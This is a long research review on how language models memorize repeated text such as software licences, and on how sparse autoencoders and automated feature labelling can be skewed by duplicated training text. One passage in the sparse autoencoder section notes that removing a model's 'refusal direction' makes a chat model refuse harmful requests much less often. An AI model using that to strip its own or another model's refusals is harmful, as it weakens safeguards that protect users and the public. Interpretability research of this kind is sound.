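The most direct solution is to compare a model that was trained on a text with one that wasn't, using the same text for both. Huang and colleagues took two copies of a partly trained Pythia model and trained them further on nearly identical data. They inserted a set of new passages at regular intervals into the data for one copy, the treatment model, but not for the other, the control model. The passages came from web pages published after The Pile was collected, and the team checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with it. Any difference between the two models on these passages must therefore come from training on them.

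The control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in passages that the treatment model had memorized, so those tokens could be predicted without memory of the passage.

For the other tokens, the team copied activations from the treatment model into the control model. This could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. No single place in the model held enough information to continue the passage.

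The transplants also showed which components had changed. For each layer, the team compared three versions of the experiment. In one, it kept the treatment model's activations out of the component under study, such as an MLP layer. In another, it fed them into the control model's own component. In the third, it replaced the component's output with the treatment model's. If p_none, p_in and p_out are the shares of memorized tokens that these versions produce, the control model's component does a fraction

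R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

of what the treatment model's component does. With shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, for example, R would be 0.5. It was above 0.5 in most layers, so most components worked largely as they had before the model saw the passages. It fell to about 0.3 in the MLP parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4, which are the likeliest places for stored text.

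In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads, so that training on the new passages could change only the MLP layers. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when training could change all the weights. They conclude that MLP layers are necessary for memorization, while a model can largely reuse the attention it learned from ordinary text.

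A head can therefore be essential for reciting a passage without having learned anything from it. The head that Stoehr and colleagues found could be an example. It might gather rare words from any text, and MLP layers might sometimes use those words to retrieve a stored notice.

The frozen model had some advantages. MLP layers contain 35% of this model's weights and attention heads only 17%, so MLP layers have more room. When a passage appeared once in 50,000 examples, training either part alone was not enough to memorize it. The new passages were news, encyclopedia articles, research papers, code and quotations from novels, whereas a licence that a model sees thousands of times from the start of training might change its attention heads more.

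The team also examined real passages that a Pythia model had memorized even though they appeared rarely in the training data. They labeled the passages by hand, classing 54% as templates, 21% as slight variants of other text, 17% as repeated or ordered sequences and 8% as combinations of common phrases. In a separate test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model that saw a new passage once could recite only about 12 tokens of it.

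Other projects compare matched texts within a single model. *Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models trained on data with passages inserted a known number of times. In one test, the data included only one of two paraphrases of a sentence, and the models began to favour that version when it appeared as few as four times. Since the two versions have the same meaning and style, this is good evidence that the models remember the wording.

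Editing a sentence from the training data is a riskier way to make a control. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) paired 92 sentences from a corpus with versions that differed by one content word and did not occur in the corpus. Models of every size gave the original a higher probability in at least 92% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. But writers choose words that fit, and a replacement usually fits less well, so a model might give the original a higher probability without having been trained on either version. The paper argues that a gap caused by memory should grow with the number of copies of the sentence, and warns that edited controls can create false evidence that a text was in the training data.

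### Duplicated passages that the model does not recite

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, added a control that the earlier searches lacked. They compared four groups of 32 sequences from the training data of Pythia models. Two groups were memorized: sequences with more than five copies in the data ("recited") and sequences with five or fewer ("recollected"). The other two groups covered the same ranges of copies, but the model could not reproduce their sequences. The team excluded repetitive sequences, and excluded code because it often contains boilerplate.

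They then measured how training on one text changes the loss on another. If Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on sequence x, averaged over a training step, and u is the amount that some text causes training to subtract from the weights, the change in loss on x is

−‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u)

A positive cosine means the text lowers the loss on x. Self-alignment is the cosine between a sequence and its own update. It would be close to 1 if training simply followed the gradient, but the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which changes the update's direction.

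In the model with a billion weights, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training and about 0.25 for recollected ones. It was about 0.18 for both control groups, so having more than five copies made no difference to sequences the model did not memorize. This is evidence that self-alignment is related to memorization rather than duplication.

Eichin and colleagues report that memorized sequences had higher self-alignment from the beginning of training, when the model could not yet have memorized anything. Some of the difference between the groups must therefore come from the text itself, which weakens the evidence. Removing code still leaves plenty of boilerplate in prose, such as legal notices. The groups may also be poorly matched on number of copies, since a sequence with six copies and one with ten thousand both count as duplicated.

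The team also proposes a reason why recited text needs so much repetition. From early in training, updates from other text and weight decay both tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, and each new copy reversed the increase. On average, updates from other text barely affected recollected sequences, so a few copies were enough.

This fits the measurements, but the recollected group includes only rare sequences that the model could still reproduce at the end of training. The model may have learned other rare sequences just as easily and then forgotten them. The copy counts also leave out near-duplicates, which could have reinforced some of the recollected sequences.

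Eichin and colleagues found that both kinds of memorization depended most on the lower layers, and that self-alignment was highest in the MLP layers. Because they had excluded code, these findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that lower layers matter only for guessable text. But they studied weight updates during training, while Dentan and colleagues compared attention weights in finished models, so the two teams may have found different parts of the same process.

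### Why recitation is easy to break

Eichin and colleagues tested their results by setting weights to zero. In the model with a billion weights, they removed the most influential 1 in 50,000 of the weights outside the vocabulary tables. The model then recited none of the memorized sequences, and its loss on the control sequences rose by less than 0.1. However, the team chose these weights using the same 64 sequences it tested the model on, so it is unknown whether removing the weights would stop the model from reciting other passages.

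Removing a single attention head, the first one in the first layer, left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, but it also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. By Hernandez and colleagues' rough figures, halving the size of a model with 800 million weights raises its loss by about 0.2, so this head contributes a lot to ordinary prediction. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

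Exact recitation is a demanding test, and small amounts of damage can make a model fail it. If a change makes a model miss one token in 20 at random, it will complete a 32-token passage only

0.95³² ≈ 19%

of the time. Eichin and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of the sequences on a published list of memorized text failed on their own hardware, probably because of tiny numerical differences. A component can therefore look essential to memory when removing it only makes the model slightly less accurate.

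This matters for the results of Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), who removed hundreds of heads at once in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They gave every head in three models an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without harming predictions on a benchmark, which was either a set of Wikipedia articles or a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Turning off these heads reduced the number of recited passages by 44% to 94%. GPT-2 XL, an older model, lost 729 of its 1,200 heads and recited 473 passages instead of 5,540, while its perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.1 to 9.2.

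Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation about as much. The largest model could recite 20,000 passages at the start, 7,222 after losing the heads chosen on the last-word benchmark, and 7,503 after random removal. For GPT-2 XL, the published random results are identical for 558 and 729 removed heads, so one set is probably a mistake. Random removal harmed general predictions far more. The chosen heads differed from the others because the model could do without them on the benchmark, not because they played a special part in memorization.

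Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorization is distributed across attention heads. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing hundreds of heads causes enough small errors to interrupt a long recitation. Those errors might hardly affect a model's average performance on a benchmark, particularly since the team used that same benchmark to choose which heads to remove. They don't report the altered model's performance on any other benchmark.

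They also looked for signs of memory in the model's confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between the two highest logits averaged 7.7 on memorized passages and 2.0 on others. On memorized passages, attention heads also put more than 95% of their attention on a single token 1.8 times as often as on the others. But the model had failed to complete the other passages, so they were bound to be less predictable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say that memorized passages still need to be compared with equally predictable text that was not memorized.

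### Separating memory by the shape of the loss

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) searched for memory using curvature rather than by comparing memorized text with other text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a single memorized passage often bends sharply, because a small change to the right weights makes the model forget it. But each passage tends to have its own sensitive directions.

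Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.1 across all the passages. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put general abilities at the top and individual memories near the bottom.

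For a weight matrix W, the method finds the main directions v_j in which the inputs vary and the main directions u_i of the gradients at the output. If μ_j and λ_i measure the sizes of that variation, W splits into pieces with strengths

C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the average curvature of each piece is roughly λ_i · μ_j. The team kept the pieces with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three MLP layers of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, using about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text to estimate the directions.

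The edited model recited only 3.4% of a set of memorized passages from its training corpus, down from almost all of them, and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. A rival method that learned from examples of memorized text reduced recitation of the first set to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The team had removed near-identical passages, such as templated code comments, so no single template could dominate the results. The quotations are a useful test because they are not boilerplate, although they too have fixed wording and probably many copies. An edit that only disabled recognition of boilerplate should have had little effect on them.

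The edit also weakened abilities other than recitation. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem it reasoned correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of less common facts fell most, with accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives dropping by 78%.

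The low-curvature directions thus seem to hold many kinds of precise, rarely used information, including passages the model can recite. Merullo and colleagues caution that some of these directions may perform calculations instead of storing answers. The directions were also in the model's upper layers (23 to 25 of 32), whereas Eichin and colleagues found the strongest effects in the lower layers. The best place to interrupt a recitation may differ from the place where the model stores the text.

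### Giving memory its own neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to control where training puts memorized text, rather than search for it in a finished model. They first tested how hard memorized text is to remove from a normally trained model. They trained one model on 20,000 different children's stories and another 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. They trained a second model on the same kind of data, but with random tokens attached to the 100 repeated items.

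Methods that find and remove the neurons (individual units of the MLP layers) responsible for memorization worked fairly well when the repeated text was random tokens, but did more damage to the model's general ability when it was natural text. The repeated stories came from the same collection as the others, so a difference in the kind of text can't explain this. The model seems to store natural text partly in the weights it uses to process similar text, so studies that plant random strings may make memorization look easier to isolate than it is.

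Ghosal and colleagues then reserved 30% of the MLP neurons as memorization sinks and kept the rest active for all documents. Each document has an identifier that switches on a fixed subset of the sinks whenever the document appears. Other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have learned about a particular document, much as in Eichin and colleagues' account of forgetting. The sinks are active less often, so what they learn about the document lasts longer. After training, the team removed all the sinks.

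In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones. Without the sinks, the models predicted new stories about as well as normally trained models did, and the smaller one did clearly better than a model that had seen each story only once. In this case, a model could keep much of the benefit of repeated text with less of the memorization.

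The method depends on recognising repeats so that they get the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. Boilerplate inside different documents would be a harder case. A licence at the top of a thousand source files would have a thousand different identifiers, so no particular set of sinks would be trained on it often. The shared neurons would be trained on it every time, so they would probably learn it the way they learn grammar.

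## Does a sparse autoencoder find the model's features or the corpus's?

If a model learns a licence the way it learns grammar, its activations should contain some trace of the licence whenever it reads one. Researchers usually look for such traces with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. They call these units latents and hope that each one matches a feature, a property of the text that the model represents.

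An SAE learns from a model's activations on a particular body of text, so its latents depend on that text as well as on the model. Frequently repeated text has more influence, and researchers have found latents for licences and web page code. They don't yet know what share of a typical dictionary such latents make up.

### How an SAE works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and features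 in these directions interfere very little as long as only a few are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder computes how active each latent i is on an activation x:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions d_i, each multiplied by how active that latent is:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

The weights w and d and the constants b and c are all learned. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

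‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs with this objective on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

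The objective doesn't measure what the model does with an activation. A latent can lower the loss by helping to rebuild activations even if later layers ignore that information. The loss is also averaged over text the researchers choose, so if that text contains ten thousand copies of a licence, the licence counts ten thousand times.

### Why repeated text attracts latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a problem of dividing up a fixed number of latents. Suppose that features don't interfere with each other, and that feature i is active on a share p_i of tokens. If the SAE uses n_i latents for that feature and its loss on each active token is then L_i(n_i), the total loss is

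Σ p_i · L_i(n_i)

In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a loss of 1 whenever the feature is on. With one, it pays only the sparsity penalty λ. The latent therefore reduces the total loss by

p_i · (1 − λ)

Since 1 − λ is the same for every feature here, an SAE with N latents does best by covering the N most frequent features. Real features also differ in how much they contribute to an activation, so a latent's value is roughly its frequency times its gain per token.

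If licences make up 0.2% of a billion tokens of text, they supply two million tokens, while a concept that occurs once in a million tokens supplies one thousand. To reduce the total loss as much as a latent for licence text in general, a latent for the concept would have to reduce the loss 2,000 times as much per token.

Even a single word of the licence can occur more often than the concept. If the two million tokens are 5,000 copies of one 400-token licence, a latent that responds to just one position in the licence would be active 5,000 times, five times as often as the latent for the concept. A large enough dictionary could therefore have hundreds of latents for one licence, although each would reduce the error less if a general licence latent had already removed much of it. Deleting all but one copy would leave 400 tokens of licence text, fewer than the concept supplies.

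Real SAE dictionaries favour frequent concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, including cities and chemical elements. Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had their own latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million such latents.

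By the same rule, a concept would need to occur about once in 130,000 tokens to have an even chance of having its own latent in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a common size. The one-in-a-million concept in the illustration would probably not have one. Licence text in general would occur about 260 times as often as the threshold requires. A single position in the licence would occur once in 200,000 tokens, just below the threshold, so latents for individual words of a licence should appear mainly in larger dictionaries.

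A model can represent a concept even if the sparse autoencoder has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They also point out that several broad latents can together identify something specific. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Experiments on artificial data are easier to interpret because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 features, with frequencies from about six in a hundred to three in a million. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Every design still explained about 71% of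 the variance.

Even when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none. So an SAE may also miss a feature for reasons unrelated to repeated text.

A frequent feature can also take up many latents. Michaud and colleagues consider features that vary continuously, like a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, with a latent for each. In one of their simulations, a single frequent feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

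A model's general representation of what kind of document it is processing might be such a feature. An SAE could split it into ever finer clusters of similar documents, and eventually the clusters would reflect what happens to be in the corpus instead of any distinction the model uses. But Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the artificial features vary in strength as well as direction, extra latents soon stopped helping.

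### Latents for boilerplate

Bricken and colleagues found latents for licence text in one of the first SAEs trained on a language model. The model had a single layer and was trained on The Pile. A series of latents responded one after another to the words of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from the warranty section of many software licences, and each latent raised the probability of the next word. The team saw this only in dictionaries with a relatively large number of latents, which fits the frequency argument.

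Another latent responded to "pone", the abbreviation for *PLOS ONE* in the journal's article identifiers. It was active on about 0.02% of tokens. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence about the corpus, since The Pile contains many scientific papers.

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, has a more recent example from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model. The latent's label describes boilerplate from developer documentation and source files, especially page headers and repeated MIT licence blocks. The latent is one of 131,072 in the SAE and is active on 2.0% of tokens. That seems high for headers and licence blocks alone, so the latent probably responds to other text as well. GPT-5 wrote the label, and readers can't check it because the catalogue shows no examples of text that activates the latent.

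These examples show that boilerplate latents exist, but none of these studies counts them, so the claim that boilerplate dominates large dictionaries is unproven. That claim could mean that a few boilerplate latents are active very often, or that thousands of latents each respond to one word of one notice.

To count boilerplate latents, researchers could mark every passage that occurs many times in the SAE's training text and measure how much of each latent's activity falls inside those passages. A latent that responds to commas will also be active in repeated text such as licences, so a latent should count as boilerplate only if the marked passages' share of its activity is far above their share of the whole text.

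### What happens when the text changes

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the SAE's training text or in the model's. They trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Changing the SAE's text while keeping the model the same can separate the two effects.

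Some of the best evidence concerns refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's activations at the end of many harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse much less often. The model therefore uses this direction, and a good dictionary should contain it.

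In Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, whether an SAE captured the refusal direction depended heavily on the SAE's training text. One SAE was trained on 400 million tokens of The Pile and another on the same amount of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and received their text in the same chat format. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. The chat SAE's most relevant latents activated at the end of harmful requests, while one of the Pile SAE's most relevant latents activated mostly on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

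This barely showed up in standard measures. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 81%. The SAE's training text also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on The Pile, even though the base model had no chatbot training.

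These results come from one small model with one SAE per dataset, and they concern which subjects are common, not duplicated text. They also show that repeated text isn't always clutter. The chat SAE's refusal latents responded mainly to the markers that end a user's turn, which recur in every conversation, so a researcher who deleted these markers as boilerplate would have lost the latents.

Training an SAE on a single subject has a similar effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs with the same number of latents, and some latents matched specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues argue that broad text fills an SAE's dictionary with frequent, generic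 patterns.

Their results are consistent with that, but medical text is also less varied than general text, so the same number of latents should reconstruct it more accurately. They also gave every example the same layout so that the SAE would need fewer latents for structure. If that worked, a rigid template may take up less of a dictionary than the same amount of varied boilerplate.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also trains SAEs on particular subjects, using text selected from the model's own training corpus. It changes the training objective to give tokens the SAE reconstructs poorly more weight than a simple average would. Rare concepts tend to produce such tokens, so this works against the advantage of frequent text.

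*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead trained SAEs on text that each model generated itself, given only a start marker. It then compared pairs of SAEs whose training differed only in its random starting point. For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and between 13% and 22% when trained on one of three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been trained to handle. In a smaller Pythia model, two of the three collections gave almost as much overlap as the model's own text.

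Ordinary web text did at least as well in nearly every comparison. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models know. In five of seven models, self-generated text did reduce the share of latents that were active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. However, using self-generated text wouldn't necessarily remove boilerplate, since a model that can recite a licence may also produce it unprompted.

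Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, suggest that larger SAEs contain more latents specific to one dataset. They ran two SAEs for a Gemma 2 model on 10 million tokens from RedPajama. In the SAE with 131,000 latents, 30% were active 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in the SAE with 16,000.

That comparison is weak evidence, because latents in a larger dictionary are usually active less often on any text. If both SAEs use a similar number of latents per token, the average latent in the larger one is active about an eighth as often. Comparing two corpora gives stronger evidence. In the larger SAE, 15% of latents were never active on the RedPajama sample, but only 1% were never active on text from The Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data. This gap may still overstate the role of the corpus, because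 only 5% of latents remained inactive when Paulo and colleagues used longer RedPajama passages that matched the length used in the SAE's training.

### Models that have learned nothing

Training an SAE on a model that has learned nothing can show how much of the dictionary comes from the text alone. Bricken and colleagues made such a model by shuffling the weights of their small model. The SAE still produced many latents for single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop. The team could not make sense of some others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

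The difference was harder to see in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. The two sets of latents often got similar scores for how well automatic descriptions fitted them. In a control that replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it occurred, the scores were near chance. Models with random weights must therefore preserve some of the text's structure.

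The latents did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract properties. In random models, the range did not widen in later layers, and most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

A latent that responds only to "MERCHANTABILITY" would look like a licence latent even in a random model, because the word hardly occurs outside warranty disclaimers. A latent that responds to ordinary words such as "the" and "software" only inside a licence is better evidence that the model recognises the licence, because it must depend on context. A random model also mixes in some context, so researchers should still check for the same kind of latent there.

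### Why agreement between SAEs doesn't settle the matter

Another check is to train an SAE twice on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, only 30% were shared. For a much smaller Pythia model, with SAEs a quarter of that size, 42% were shared.

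One of the unshared latents responded to common words in formal and legal text, such as disclaimers and licensing terms. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for legal language, although another latent or group of latents could have carried the same information.

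Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and that overlap was higher after longer training. Latents that were active more often were generally more likely to recur, though a fair number of frequent latents appeared with only one seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

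Unstable latents were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned surface details more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them and in 11% of descriptions of stable latents. Removing unstable latents made the model's predictions only slightly worse, even though the team removed four times as many as in the equivalent test with stable ones.

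Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each SAE divided that region differently. For example, one SAE might have separate latents for licences and court opinions, while another has one for legal vocabulary and one for capital letters. Both could reconstruct the same activations, so neither would be a list of the model's own units.

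These tests can't show whether a latent comes from the model or the corpus, because every SAE in them was trained on the same text. If ten thousand copies of a licence produce a latent in one run, they will probably produce a similar one in the next. By the frequency argument, a latent for common boilerplate should be among the most stable. Agreement between seeds is evidence that a latent isn't an accident of SAE training, but it could still exist because of the corpus.

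Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained language models has the same limitation, because both models trained on The Pile and so would have seen the same licences. The activity of a typical latent in one model correlated at 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### When the model really represents boilerplate

A latent for licences may be a real feature of the model. Some licences appear thousands of times in training data, and models can reproduce them word for word, so the models must represent something about them. An SAE with no latents for such memorised text would miss part of what the model learned. On this view, a corpus full of boilerplate is the right one for the SAE because it resembles the model's training data.

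A latent would respond to licence text in the same way whether or not the model used the information, so the latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence than its response. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training never uses these effects, so if they make sense, the model must be the reason. They read from the weights which next tokens a latent makes more or less likely. They also set the latent to zero and record how the model's loss changes at each token (ablation), and hold it at a high value while the model generates text (pinning).

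Ablating a licence latent should make the next word of the licence harder to predict and barely change predictions on other text. Pinning the latent should make the model produce licence wording in unrelated text. If neither happens, the latent probably reflects how often the text occurred in the corpus. The chain of warranty latents in Bricken and colleagues' model looks promising by this test, because each latent favoured the correct next word. This effect is easy to read from the weights of a one-layer model.

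It is much harder to tell whether a model uses a latent when the latent is in the middle of a large model. The tokens that the Qwen latent promotes most directly include "filler", "golden" and "unstable", which have nothing to do with licences, and the effects are tiny. But later layers can completely change the latent's influence, so this isn't good evidence that the model doesn't use it. To find out, researchers would need to ablate the latent and run the rest of the model.

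Strong activity is also a poor guide to importance. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. They ranked latents by how much removing each one lowered the score of the correct answer, Sacramento, relative to a wrong one. The latent for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked in the top five but was only the 70th most active. Three of the ten most active latents ranked in the top ten. Similarly, a latent that responds strongly to a licence could contribute little to predicting its text.

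Paulo and colleagues turn pinning into a score. If z is a description of a latent's effect, such as "makes the model write licence text", a second language model estimates how probable z is after reading some output. The score is

S = E[log p(z | output with the latent changed)] − E[log p(z | normal output)]

where E is an average over many prompts. A strong enough push can force a model to repeat the same few words, which would be easy to describe whatever the latent was. The team therefore compares only interventions that alter the model's predictions by the same amount.

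A causal effect still doesn't prove that the SAE has found one of the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts were held at or near their random starting values. On a test of changing one fact in the model while leaving others alone, these SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Changing any direction that overlaps with information the model uses can have an effect. Researchers should therefore check that changing the licence latent has a larger and more specific effect than changing random directions of the same size.

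The most direct test would compare models instead of latents. Huang, Yang and Potts trained two nearly identical models, only one of which saw a set of new passages. Researchers could do the same with a licence, then train an SAE on each model using the same text, including many copies of the licence. If a latent for the licence appeared in both SAEs, its presence would not show whether a model had memorized the licence. If the latent appeared only for the model trained on the licence, or had a clear effect only in that model, it would be good evidence of something the model had learned.

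### The missing deduplication experiment

The opposite comparison would keep the model fixed and train one SAE on text with duplicates and another on the same text without them. No such experiment appears to have been published. It would need several seeds for each version of the text, because two SAEs trained on identical text from a model like Llama 3 8B can differ in 70% of their latents when only the seed differs. A single pair would therefore show a large difference whether or not duplicates mattered. Both versions would also need the same number of tokens, with new text replacing the deleted copies.

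Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on small selections from a stream of 500 million activations. One method picked activations at random, so frequent text stayed frequent. The other repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those it had already chosen. Copies of a passage in the same context produce identical activations, so the second method should rarely pick more than one copy of each.

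Random selection gave SAEs that better preserved the model's predictions. This fits the frequency argument, since those SAEs were trained on each kind of text as often as it occurred. Selecting for variety gave latents that were easier to describe automatically in 79% of comparisons. This doesn't clearly favour deduplication, because selecting for variety also tended to pick unusually large activations. In one Gemma 2 model, the activations in the smallest selection made this way were 29% larger than average, which could have changed the latents even if the text had contained no duplicates.

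## How does repetitive text mislead the labelling and scoring of features?

An SAE produces thousands of unnamed latents, which researchers usually label using automated interpretation. One language model writes a description of each latent from examples of text that activates it, and another model scores the description on further examples. If many of the examples are copies of one passage, the description may fit only that passage. It can still score highly, because the scoring examples may include more copies.

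### Where copies enter

Paulo and colleagues described latents in Gemma and Llama models in four steps:

1. They collected activations on 10 million tokens of text, in chunks of 256 tokens.
2. For each latent, they chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active.
3. They gave these excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and it wrote a short description.
4. They gave the description to a scoring model, which used it to predict the latent's activity in a mixture of active and inactive excerpts.

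The last step has several versions. In detection, the scoring model judges whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for the other two).

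Copies of a licence in the same context have identical activations, so if one copy ranks among a latent's strongest examples, the others tie with it. The model that writes the description is then given the same passage many times. The scoring examples come from the same pool, so they can include the same copies.

Repetitive text is most likely to mislead researchers when they use only the strongest examples. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol that takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and keeps the 20 that activate a latent most. GPT-4 describes the latent from five of them, and the scoring test uses another five highly activating fragments and five random ones. Taking one fragment per line prevents overlap between fragments of the same line, but two lines can still contain the same text.

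### Twenty examples that amount to one

Suppose that 18 of a latent's 20 strongest examples are copies of one licence and the other two are unrelated passages. If w is the share of the examples that each distinct text accounts for, the effective number of distinct examples is

1/Σw² = 1/(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.2

Suppose 20 passages activate a feature, and 18 of them are copies of the same software licence. If a researcher picks five at random for a language model to describe, there is a 55% chance that all five are the licence, and the model will then probably write something like "software licence text". Of the 15 passages left for scoring, 13 are also the licence, so the description is right for 13 and wrong for two, an accuracy of 87%. If it also correctly rules out every random passage, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive text) is 93%.

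But the latent might respond to any text that grants permission on conditions, and the two other passages might be a rental agreement and a museum's rules on photography. The researcher could check this by grouping the copies before dividing the examples, so that the licence is used either for writing the description or for scoring it, but not both. If the description comes from the licence, only the two other passages are left to test it. The description fails on both, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

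The 93% is a fair estimate of how well the description predicts strong activity in a corpus with this many copies, but poor evidence of how well it does so in text without them.

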